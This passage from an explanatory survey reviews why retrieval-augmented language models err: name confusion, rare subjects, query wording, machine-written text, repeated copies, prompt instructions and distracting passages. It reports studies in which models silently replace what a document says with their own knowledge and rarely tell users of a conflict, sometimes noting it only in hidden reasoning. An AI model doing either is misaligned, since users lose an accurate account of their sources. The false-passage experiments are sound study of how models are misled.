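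Newer systems seem to confuse periods and companies less often. *NumTrace* (2026) asked AI agents 540 questions each and traced the numbers in their answers to sources in financial filings. It counts an error as "right number, wrong account" when the value matches the source but its description does not. On questions about financial statements, these errors made up 0.7%, 1.8% and 5.4% of the scored numbers for three agents. Across all questions, the agents attached the number to the wrong financial concept in 64% of these errors, to the wrong period in 13%, and to the wrong entity or scope in 12%. Wrong values were also rare, at about 2% of scored numbers, though at least one came from a source that a later filing had superseded.

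These rates are not comparable with Seekr's, because *NumTrace* counts individual numbers and Seekr counts whole answers. In addition, *NumTrace*'s binding check compares the agent's description of a number with the source, not with the question, so an agent that correctly reports last year's revenue, labelled as last year's, would pass even if the user had asked about this year. The breakdown still suggests that getting the right company and year is only part of the problem, and that two lines of one table can be as easy to confuse as two reports.

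### One name, several people

Seekr's questions had one correct statement each, but a question containing a person's name may be ambiguous. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, give the example "Where was Michael Jordan educated?" Several people have that name, and a search may well return documents about more than one of them. The researchers collected sets of documents about different entities with the same name, using Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that a name could refer to. They then generated questions containing the ambiguous name, along with the answers that the documents support.

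A good reply to such a question distinguishes between the people and gives each one's education. Lee and colleagues found that the leading models of the time often gave ambiguous answers or wrongly merged information about different people. A merged answer is particularly hard to catch. Some document supports each fact, so a program that checks the facts one at a time would find nothing wrong, even though the person described doesn't exist.

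In these cases, every document is relevant to the question as worded, so the search has not failed. Better ranking could make the problem worse. If the retriever returns only passages about the basketball player, a user who meant another Michael Jordan gets a clear, well-supported answer about the wrong man, with no sign that the name is ambiguous. Retrieving passages about several Michael Jordans gives the model a chance to detect the ambiguity and request clarification.

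A case in Canada shows how confusing two people can harm one of them. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing an AI-generated Google summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. MacIsaac later learned that the content came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name, according to *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (The Canadian Press, 2025). He said Google had apologised, and the First Nation apologised publicly. He sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million in February 2026, but a notice of discontinuance ended the case on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

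The explanation of the error comes from MacIsaac, and a case that ends this way produces no ruling on the facts. If he is right, a shared surname and region were enough to cause the error, and the articles may have been accurate. That would make it a fairly clear case of entity confusion. It is probably also a case of amplification, because a model answering from memory would have been unlikely to invent a criminal record for a well-known musician, but there is no closed-book answer to compare it with.

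### Obscure subjects fail twice

MacIsaac is famous enough that many models would have learned something about him in training. The problem is worse for people and works that few have written about, because the model has learned little about them and the search is also less likely to find passages about them.

*When Not to Trust Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced PopQA, measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. It found that models answering from memory were much more accurate on popular subjects than on obscure ones. Larger models improved mainly on the popular subjects.

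Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, tested retrievers on plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" Retrievers that compare vectors did far worse than keyword search, and they handled only common entities well unless they had been trained on the same pattern of question. This is probably because the encoder has seen too few examples of a rare name to give it a distinctive vector. The retriever may then return a passage about someone else's birthplace.

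Shared names add to the difficulty. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) compared queries about more and less popular holders of the same name. Retrievers were about twice as likely to return the wrong documents for the less popular one. Both papers tested retrievers from 2021. Later retrievers have had more and better training data, so the gaps may have narrowed, but the underlying cause, a shortage of text about obscure things, remains.

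These weaknesses do more harm when they affect the same questions. Suppose half of all questions concern famous subjects, on which the model's memory fails 20% of the time and the search fails 10% of the time. The other half concern obscure subjects, on which memory fails 90% of the time and the search 50%. If the failures are independent within each half, both fail on 2% of the famous questions and 45% of the obscure ones, or 23.5% overall. If the average failure rates were the same but did not vary by subject, both would fail on only 16.5%. In the additional 7% of questions, the model has neither a good passage nor any memory that might contradict a bad one.

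A passage about a namesake can lead the model to a wrong answer even when it wouldn't have known the right one. With no passages, it might have admitted that it didn't know. Models tend to decline less often when they have passages, so wrong answers can multiply even though few right ones disappear. Searching is still useful for obscure subjects, since the model has little else to go on.

### The wording of the question

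Users often include an answer in the question, and the search then looks for text that resembles it. Someone who asks "Why is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" will get passages that mention the Great Wall, visibility and the Moon. Some repeat the myth and some debunk it, and similarity scores can't reliably rank the debunkings higher because both kinds contain nearly the same words. The order depends on incidental differences in wording and on how many copies of each the collection holds.

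The wording of a question can also bias which passages are retrieved, even when the question contains nothing false. If one person searches for a drug's benefits and another searches for its risks, both may get entirely accurate passages yet form opposite impressions of whether to take it. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the bias in standard RAG to searching once with a poorly formulated query. Systems that write their own queries have the same weakness, and can also base a query on a wrong intermediate answer.

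Small changes of wording can also change a model's answer, even when the question stays the same. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) studied how often this happens on multiple-choice tests in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. For each question, they estimate self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt get the same answer, and they call the question consistent if this is at least 0.8. With ten versions, that allows one deviating answer but not two. They then class each question as consistently right, consistently wrong, or random. The random group includes questions that the model happens to get right on the standard prompt.

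Average accuracy hides most of this variation. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% whatever order the options came in, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, but its answers to about 60% of the questions changed with the order. The model answered without retrieved documents, so a RAG system built on such a model would be inconsistent even with a perfect search.

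To see what the search adds, the researchers gave models Wikipedia passages for two sets of questions, FEVER and Wiki-FACTOR, and had a small language model paraphrase each question. As expected, retrieval moved many questions into the consistently right group. Among the remaining errors, some questions moved from consistently wrong to random, and a smaller number moved from random to consistently wrong.

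The researchers traced the randomness to the search by measuring how often different wordings fetched different documents. If $R(x)$ is the document that the retriever returns for a query and $x_k^{i}$ is wording $i$ of question $k$, the measure over $n$ questions is

$$\alpha_R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\;\mathbf{1}\!\left[R(x_k^{i})\neq R(x_k^{j})\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two documents differ and 0 if they don't. The value was significantly higher for questions with random answers than for the others. The natural reading is that a paraphrase fetches a different document, and the different document produces a different answer.

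This result has several limitations. The measure counts a question if any wording fetches a different document, so it rises with the number of wordings. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 10% chance of changing the document, 65% of questions would count. The measure also doesn't show whether the new document was worse. Hard questions might have both unstable searches and unstable answers without one causing the other, so a fairer test would hold the document fixed while changing the wording. The researchers didn't check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. They also used BM25, which matches words directly and is therefore sensitive to every synonym. A retriever that compares vectors should be steadier, since it is trained partly for that, but the narrow gaps between near copies suggest that a small shift in the question's vector could still reorder them.

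Turning a consistent error into a random one may not be harmful. Ganesh and colleagues found that common methods of detecting hallucinations mostly pick up inconsistency, whether or not the answer is correct, so an error that comes and goes is easier to detect than one the model repeats every time. The shift in the other direction, from random to consistently wrong, is smaller but more worrying. A model that was in effect guessing now seems to give the same false answer each time. A user who rephrases the question would take that consistency as a good sign, and a program that looks for inconsistency wouldn't flag the answer.

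### Machine-written text

Search can also favor text written by language models, which makes up a growing share of the web. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite human-written passages while keeping their meaning, then put both versions in one collection. Rerankers and neural retrievers tended to rank the machine-written version higher, but keyword methods did not have the same preference. Because the two versions had the same content, the difference must come mostly from style.

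Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Perplexity Trap* that neural retrievers favor machine-written text because it has low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict its words. Its perplexity is low because a model wrote it by choosing likely words. Most neural retrievers start out as language models before training for search, and the researchers found that these retrievers treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. They also found that correcting the scores for perplexity when the system runs reduces the bias. Identifying a cause and testing it this way strengthens the original finding.

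A retriever that favors machine-written style does no harm by ranking a rewrite of an accurate passage first, but the preference becomes a problem when the text contains an error. One model misstates a fact, someone publishes the output, a retriever ranks it above the human-written original, and a second model repeats the error with an apparent source. The second answer may then enter the collection too.

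Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this loop in *Spiral of Silence*. They had language models answer questions with retrieved text, added the answers to the collection, and repeated the process. Machine-written text consistently outranked human-written text, which lost influence on later answers. The researchers warn that false machine-written text could push accurate information out of view.

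A small calculation shows why the ranking matters so much. Suppose that human-written passages are wrong at a rate $h$, that a share $m$ of the passages a model relies on are machine-written and wrong at the previous round's rate $e_t$, and that each round of writing adds new errors at a rate $a$. As long as the rates are low,

$$e_{t+1}=(1-m)h+m\,e_t+a\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e^*=h+\frac{a}{1-m}$$

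where $e^*$ is the level at which the error rate settles. With $h$ and $a$ both at 5%, it settles at 10% if no machine-written text comes back, 15% if half of the passages are machine-written, and 30% if four-fifths are. A retriever that favours machine-written text raises $m$ above its share of the collection, and the error rate climbs faster as $m$ approaches 1. The model's tendency to trust such text once it has read it would raise the effective $m$ further.

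The formula makes the pessimistic assumption that no model ever corrects an error it reads. The simulation is also biased towards a strong effect, because it adds texts that models wrote in answer to the same questions that are asked again in the next round. These texts resemble the questions so closely that they would rank highly even if style had no effect on ranking. On the open web, people publish only some of what models write, and search engines also rank pages by things like a site's reputation. A company's internal collection may be closer to the simulation. If staff save AI-written summaries next to the original records, each summary covers the same subject as its source in plainer language and adds a near copy that the next search can return.

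## Why does a model accept a false passage over what it knows?

When a search returns a false passage, the model's answer depends on how it weighs the passage against its parametric knowledge. Researchers call a disagreement between the two, or between two passages, a knowledge conflict. Accepting a false passage is not always a flaw in the model, because it usually has no direct way to detect that the passage is false, and a reliable source should change a reader's mind. Before judging the experiments, it helps to work out how far a sensible reader would defer to the passage.

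### What a sensible reader would do

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A reader who is 70% sure of A consults a source that is right 80% of the time, and the source gives B. If A is true, the source has made an error, which has a probability of 0.2. If B is true, the source is right, which has a probability of 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence in A should fall to

$$P(A\mid\text{source gives }B)=\frac{0.7\times0.2}{0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.8}=\frac{0.14}{0.38}\approx 0.37$$

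The reader should therefore switch to B. Switching replaces a right answer with a wrong one in 37% of such conflicts, but keeping A would be wrong in the other 63%. An experiment that uses only false passages measures the losses from switching and none of the gains.

With two possible answers, a reader should switch when the source is more reliable than the reader is confident. The source in the example divides the odds on A by four. A reader who starts 95% sure of A should still be 83% sure afterwards, and one who starts 99% sure should be 96% sure, so neither should give up A.

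Copies create a different problem because they can be mistaken for independent evidence. If three independent sources, each right 80% of the time, all gave B, confidence in A should fall from 70% to about 3.5%. But if the three passages are reprints of one article, they count as one source, and confidence in A should still be 37%. A reader who counts them separately will be 96.5% sure of B when the evidence justifies only 63%.

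Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how far models depart from Bayes' rule. They gave open models a problem together with a suggested answer, such as 4 × 28 + 15 with a calculator's report of 137 (the right answer is 127). Beforehand, they recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer on its own. Their formula for what happens next is, in simplified form,

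$$\text{final odds}=(\text{initial odds})^{w}\times\text{effect of the evidence}$$

A Bayesian reader has $w=1$. The nine models tested on arithmetic had values between 0.20 and 0.65, so they all gave too little weight to what they had already worked out. With $w=0.4$ and the same 80% source, a model that starts 95% sure of A ends up 45% sure and switches to B. A Bayesian reader would still be 83% sure of A.

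The weight was lower when the suggestion came as a tool's output (0.00 to 0.44) than when a user stated it (0.30 to 0.85). Retrieved passages seem closer to a tool's output than to a user's opinion, but the problems came from arithmetic, logic and science, so the exact weights may not apply to documents. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found that models' confidence responded to true evidence much as Bayesian theory requires, but not to other kinds of evidence.

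### Right answers given up

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tests how models handle conflicts between a retrieved document and what they already know. It has 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. The researchers altered the answers in the documents by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with anything from a near match to an absurd invention. Six models answered each question without the document and then with it.

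| Model | Took the document's false answer when its own was right | Kept its own false answer when the document was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

The models of 2024 were far more likely to accept a false document when their own answer was right than to reject a true one when their own answer was wrong. Deferring to documents makes some sense, because GPT-4o answered only 46.7% of the questions correctly on its own and would have scored higher by following any document that is right more than half the time. Wu and colleagues deliberately included many more false documents than a normal search would return, and they warn against treating the rates as typical.

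A better sign of good judgement is whether a model keeps its own answer more often when it has reason to. The researchers could test this only on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, which give access to the probabilities of the words they write. They measured a model's confidence by the probability of the words in its closed-book answer. For each 10-point rise in confidence, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. Going from no confidence to complete confidence would therefore lower the rate by at most 45 points, whereas a sensible reader would go from nearly always following the document to hardly ever following it. Part of the shortfall may come from the measure, since GPT-4o's average confidence was 67.5%, well above its accuracy, and some discounting of that confidence was therefore justified.

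Models were less likely to accept implausible errors. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, while the original document gave 30 mg. It accepted an altered figure of 45 mg but returned to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. The altered figures that the model accepts are therefore the ones that a user would also find believable.

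A simple way to choose between the model's answers with and without the document is to compare its confidence in each. With the two scores adjusted for their different ranges, this method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the conflicts from 61.5% to 75.4%. But the model also kept a wrong answer of its own in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%, so the method could easily do more harm than good where documents are rarely wrong.

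### Three reprints of one error

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether models count copies as separate evidence. It used 80 false claims about invented people, so that no model could check them against memory. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a mid-sized model, the share rose from 21% to 90%.

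It may be reasonable for a model to accept a claim about an unknown person from one report. The error is the jump in acceptance when the report is repeated. Three outlets' decisions to print a story might add a little evidence, but no more than that when a note in the prompt states that all the reports are reprints of one wire story. The note made no significant difference to Llama or phi4, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76% to zero. Acceptance by the two smaller models did not simply rise with the number of copies. With ten copies, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 50%, fewer than with three.

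A model's memory of well-known facts protects it considerably. Three copies of a false claim that contradicted such a fact raised phi4's acceptance from 7% to only 24%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. Still, an ordinary search could easily return such copies. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 news articles had a near copy at another outlet. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment on 13 open models in which repetition could even reverse the models' preference for credible sources.

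### "ONLY on the provided context"

A designer can also tell a model to disregard its memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) suggests that this instruction explains much of the damage from false passages. In the study, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from three retrieved passages. Simple rules altered the passages after retrieval by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. One rule, for example, changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Madrid.

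| Passages altered | Right answers lost | All answers that repeated an altered fact | All answers that abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The second column covers questions the model answered correctly with clean passages. It counts an answer as lost if it was no longer correct, including when the model abstained. Much of the loss therefore consists of refusals rather than repeated falsehoods. The model repeated swapped names in 15.2% of answers and swapped numbers in another 15.2%, but it repeated inserted negations in only 1.1%. The 1.1% figure is a lower bound because the scoring program checked only for explicit negative words.

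Fasolino's prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". When given three true but irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. Yet with no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.6% when given clean retrieved passages. Fasolino concludes that the instruction makes the passages replace the model's memory rather than compete with it.

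That explains the results with irrelevant passages, where the model did what the prompt required, better than the results with altered ones. If the passages had fully replaced memory, a model that received three false ones should usually have repeated them, but it abstained about four times as often as it repeated them. The simple edits may have left contradictions in the text, or the model's memory may still have had some influence. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

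The study's numbers are also rough. It tested one small model on 37 distinct questions, and the 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The rules could alter only passages that contained something to change, so the table's rows cover different mixes of questions. The increase is too large to be chance, but how much each further passage adds is uncertain. The questions were also about famous subjects. Someone who is 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris should still be 61% sure after three independent sources, each right 80% of the time, place it in Madrid. Without the instruction, giving up such an answer would clearly be a fault.

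### Newer models and other instructions

A stronger test of the explanation keeps the passages fixed and changes the instruction. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) did this with 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training data ended. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a false passage for each question. The baseline prompt told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed correct if the two conflicted. GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 42.7% of the questions and o4-mini to 33.9%.

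Another prompt told the models to check first whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to treat it as the primary basis for the answer. The share of false answers rose sharply, to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and 87.0% for o4-mini. The check mainly covered relevance and consistency, and a fluent false passage has both. Even with true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it abstained more.

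Telling the model to put the passage first seems to do more harm than asking it for a check. On 902 questions about recent events, o4-mini repeated the false answer in 82.3% of cases with the baseline prompt, 97.3% with a prompt that put the passage first, and 95.6% with a prompt that also asked for a check. The prompts differed in other wording too, so the comparison is not exact.

Lai and Huang tested a prompt with the opposite priority, which warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. Across the five models tested on older events, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the right answers that the checking prompt had displaced, and it barely changed accuracy with true passages. The models still had the knowledge, and the instruction largely determined whether they used it.

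But instructions can't be the whole explanation. Even though the baseline prompt told the models to keep the answer they believed, DeepSeek-V3 repeated the false answer to about 63% of the questions it could answer from memory, and Llama 4 Maverick to about 70%, as calculated from the published averages. On events after the end of training, about which the models knew almost nothing, GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer in 92.0% of cases. A sensible reader with so little knowledge would mostly do the same, and changing the prompt can't supply what the model never learned.

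Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found the same tendency with no system prompt. They chose 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro each answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They then generated documents that argued for a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test, the models chose the document's answer in most cases, although GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others.

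Only about a third of the replies mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning, which many chat products hide, than in their replies. In realistic writing tasks, the models flagged nearly all the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Following a convincing document may be reasonable for a model that is only 80% reliable on the question, but not mentioning the conflict is harder to defend, because it deprives the user of the only clue that something needs checking.

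### Copying and remembering inside the model

A language model computes each word of its answer through a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier text, including the retrieved passages. Feed-forward networks then add information the model learned in training. Both add to the same running vector, which the model converts after the last layer into a score for every possible next word.

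A model accepts a false passage if copying from the passage adds more to the false answer's score than memory adds to the true answer's score. As a much simplified example, suppose copying adds 3 to the score for "Madrid" and memory adds 2 to the score for "Paris". The probability of "Madrid" is then $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or 73%. If copying adds 2 and memory adds 3, the probability of "Paris" is 73% instead.

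Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, tried to measure both contributions in Llama-2-7B. For each attention head, they took the tenth of the passage's tokens that received most attention, averaged the vectors of those tokens into $e$, and compared the result with the vector $x$ of the newly generated token. For each feed-forward network, they converted the running vector into next-word probabilities $q$ before and after the network's contribution, and measured how much they had changed:

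$$\text{context score}=\cos(e,x)\qquad\text{knowledge score}=\mathrm{JSD}\left(q_{\text{before}}\,\|\,q_{\text{after}}\right)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.

Sun and colleagues applied these scores to replies that people had marked as supported or hallucinated. In the hallucinated replies, context scores were lower for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and knowledge scores were higher in the later layers. The result for the heads is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because every head's score uses the same final vectors, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. More convincingly, when they disrupted the heads that specialise in copying, or amplified the late feed-forward networks, the model became worse at predicting supported replies than when they did the same to other components.

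All the passages in that study were accurate, so it shows how a model's memory can override a passage when it shouldn't. Kawada and Kellis studied the opposite case, in which a wrong suggestion overrides what the model knows, in arithmetic and science experiments. In a Llama and a Qwen model, the wrong suggestion took over the answer about four-fifths of the way through the layers. This happened mainly because the wrong answer's score rose, an effect nine times larger than the drop in the right answer's score. This fits the *FutureBench* result that a different instruction can bring the right answer back.

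The same experiments suggest why asking a model to check a passage may not help. Models that correctly rejected a suggested answer to a logic problem when asked to check it still adopted that answer in 93% to 100% of cases when asked to solve the problem. In a Llama model, the researchers could read the model's judgement of the suggested answer from its internal state, but altering that part of the state barely changed the answer it gave. In a Gemma model, the same kind of alteration did change the answer. So a model may contain a correct judgement that has no effect on what it writes, and how often this happens probably varies between models.

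A model does not seem to have one fixed set of components for passages and another for memory. Earlier experiments that *That's Deprecated!* (2025) describes gave some support to such a division, since disabling selected "context heads" or "memory heads" could change how a model resolved a conflict. However, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in the conflict, so intervening on a single head is unreliable. Relevant and irrelevant passages also use many of the same neurons. In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) identified 7,380 neurons involved in processing relevant passages and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, with 6,240 on both lists. Disabling the components that let a model accept false passages would probably block many true ones as well.

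### Silent corrections

Models also make the opposite error, replacing what a document states with what they learned in training. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks for a summary of a student's essay. The essay describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period, but the summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary is correct about Confucius, but the teacher can't use it to mark the essay because it hides the student's mistake.

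Researchers replaced names and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise them. GPT-4o silently restored the original detail in 5.35% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini about half as often. The rate was 11.81% for details in the first quarter of a text and 0.97% for those in the last quarter. Larger models generally restored more details, presumably because they store more knowledge.

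When a retrieved passage is false, a model may protect the user by silently correcting it. In a likely example from *ClashEval*, a document called a tennis player "Sandy Bubbleyumya" and GPT-4o answered with the real name, Sandy Gumulya, although its closed-book answer had been a different person. But if the document is newer than the model's training data, the same behavior replaces a correct answer with an outdated one. Even when the correction helps, the user gets a citation that doesn't support the answer.

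Li and colleagues roughly halved the rate of silent corrections for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by instructing the models to use only the given text and no internal knowledge. But Fasolino blames nearly the same instruction for the damage from false passages, because it removes the model's main defence against a false document. It would be better for the model to give both the document's claim and its own answer, and to point out that they differ. Of the five models that Luo and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 came closest to this, since it usually carried out the task and corrected the false claim most often. Sonnet 5 refused more often but was less likely to mention the conflict when it went ahead. A debate between a model with passages and one without them can also reveal such disagreements.

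### Passages written by other models

If retrievers favour machine-written text, it matters whether the models that read it also trust it more, but the evidence on this is indirect. The false passages in *FutureBench* were almost all machine-written, and models accepted them at high rates. The documents that Luo and colleagues generated misled models more often than the false evidence in two older test sets did. However, the passages in both studies were also fluent, coherent and on topic. Neither study ran a direct test, which would compare human-written and machine-written passages of equal quality that make the same false claim.

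A false passage may persuade a model for reasons other than good writing. Kawada and Kellis found that models are most easily persuaded by the mistakes they tend to make themselves. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time when the prompt suggested it, but accepted comparable wrong answers only 6.4% of the time. This is sensible up to a point, since any reader should find a claim more convincing if it already seemed likely. It becomes a problem when the passage and the reader share a source of error. Two models that learned from much the same web text probably share many misconceptions, so a passage written by one would confirm the other's mistake without adding independent evidence.

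## Which unhelpful passages mislead a model most?

Passages that state falsehoods are the most likely to mislead a model, but a search probably returns many more true passages that don't answer the question. The damage from each kind depends on how often it misleads and how often it appears. The table shows the main kinds, with examples lightly adapted from *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024), *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) and *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

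| Kind of passage | Question | Content of the passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random text | Who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo? | A history of Android versions |
| Same topic, no answer | What colour was Napoleon's horse? | The colour of his first wife's horse |
| Hypothetical situation | What is a traditional gift for a fifth anniversary? | Couples in ancient Rome went on a week-long hunting trip |
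| Hedged claim | How did the Egyptians build the pyramids? | They may have used an encircling embankment of brick, earth and sand |
| Denied falsehood | Which film has the song "On the Road Again"? | Many people wrongly believe it was *Smokey and the Bandit II* |
| Outright falsehood | Which city hosted the 2004 Olympics? | New York won the games |

### The distracting effect

Amiraz and colleagues measure how strongly a passage distracts a model by how likely the model is to answer from it. They give the model a question $q$ and one passage $p$ that doesn't contain the answer. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect is then

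$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{model abstains}\mid q,p)$$

A passage scores 0.1 if the model is 90% likely to abstain. The program takes this probability from the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so it can score a passage without generating text.

The score counts every answer as a distraction, even a correct one that the model gives from memory. It is also too high for models that ignore the instruction to abstain, as Falcon-3-3B often did. Both problems affect all the passages for one question in much the same way, so the score is better for comparing those passages than as an absolute measure.

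The researchers took 4,700 questions from four datasets, searched Wikipedia for each, and removed the passages that contained or implied the reference answer. They then measured how much the remaining passages distracted seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Unhelpful passages that the search ranked higher were more distracting on average. Adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect among the top five passages. A reranker removes passages that are easy to recognise as irrelevant, so the unhelpful ones left resemble answers more closely, and the answering model is more likely to mistake them for answers.

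Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote four kinds of passages for the same questions. On average, hedged claims distracted the models most, and passages on a related topic distracted them least. But for about half the questions, the most distracting passages came from the reranked search, and those are also on topic. So a passage's category alone doesn't reliably predict how much it will mislead a model. It seems to matter more whether the passage contains something that could pass for an answer.

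For example, when asked when *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005), the search returned a passage from the same Wikipedia article as the answer, stating that a later dubbed version aired there from 29 September 2007. This passage had the maximum score of 1.0 on all seven models, and Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even when the prompt also contained the correct passage.

The models' scores correlated strongly with one another, and the researchers argue that the distracting effect is largely a property of the passage. If so, switching models may reduce errors, but many of the same passages will still cause them. All the 3B models were easier to distract than the larger ones in their families.

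The researchers tested whether the score predicts wrong answers by adding one distracting passage to a prompt that already held the gold passage. A hard distractor, with a score above 0.8, lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 5.9 points (Llama-3.3-70B) to 11.5 points (Qwen-2.5-3B). A weak one, with a score below 0.2, lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. The researchers removed only passages that supported the reference answer, so some of the apparent harm may come from questions with more than one acceptable answer.

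### "On the Road Again"

In the paper's main example, a model answers incorrectly even though the right answer is in its prompt. The question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". According to the gold passage, Willie Nelson wrote it for *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage begins, "Many people believe, though it's not actually correct," that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and then repeats that this is a misconception. With both passages in the prompt, Falcon-3-3B answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When a passage about other Nelson songs in films replaced the distracting one, the model answered correctly.

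The researchers class the harmful passage as a hedged claim, but it is a denial. Anyone who understood it would rule out the film that Falcon chose. The model appears to have used the title without taking the "not" into account. The passage scored 0.97 to 1.0 with the three 3B models and 0.04 to 0.44 with the larger ones, with the lowest score from Llama-3.3-70B.

Larger models aren't always harder to mislead, though. The correct answer to who started "roses are red, violets are blue" is Edmund Spenser. A generated passage denies that it was Shakespeare, Byron or Chaucer, and credits the French poet Pierre de Ronsard with early verses comparing flowers. The passage scored 0.09 on Llama-3.2-3B, 0.98 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 on Llama-3.3-70B. The 8B model correctly avoided the three names the passage denied, but it answered Ronsard, the name the passage put forward. Scores can differ widely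 between models on a single passage even when they correlate strongly across thousands.

### True passages against false ones

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares true and false passages that point to the same wrong answer. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the true passage gives the 2016 rate with the correct year, while the false one gives the same rate but dates it to 2015. The 959 multiple-choice questions cover mismatches of time, place and entity.

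Six open models first answered each question without any passages. When a model had answered correctly, adding the true passage made it switch to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases, and adding the false passage did so in 75.4%. A few of the correct answers were presumably lucky guesses that any change to the prompt might have overturned, but luck can't explain rates this high.

Adding the gold passage cut the rates to 0.9% for the true passage and 21.0% for the false one. The true passage is compatible with the gold passage because they give rates for different years, while the false one contradicts it. If these rates held in ordinary use, true passages about the wrong thing would cause more errors than false ones once searches returned them more than 2.6 times as often, or more than 23 times as often when the gold passage was also present.

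The 0.9% probably understates the harm in practice, because *MisleadQA*'s passages state the year, place or entity, and a passage cut from the middle of a document may not. This difference may be why the hard distractors of Amiraz and colleagues did much more damage alongside a gold passage. Even with these details stated, the models recognised only 62.4% of the true passages as being about something else when asked directly. They still chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions where they had recognised the mismatch.

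The models chose the wrong answer in 38.1% of cases when the false passage came first, but in only 3.9% when the gold passage came first. The prompt put the question before the passages, so the better order placed the gold passage next to the question. Cuconasu and colleagues put the question last and also found that the gold passage worked best next to it. With 18 distracting passages in the prompt, Llama 2 scored 37.8% with the gold passage beside the question, 23.5% with it at the far end and 18.0% with it in the middle. A designer can't simply apply this, because the system has no label showing which passage is the gold one.

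### Training on hard distractors

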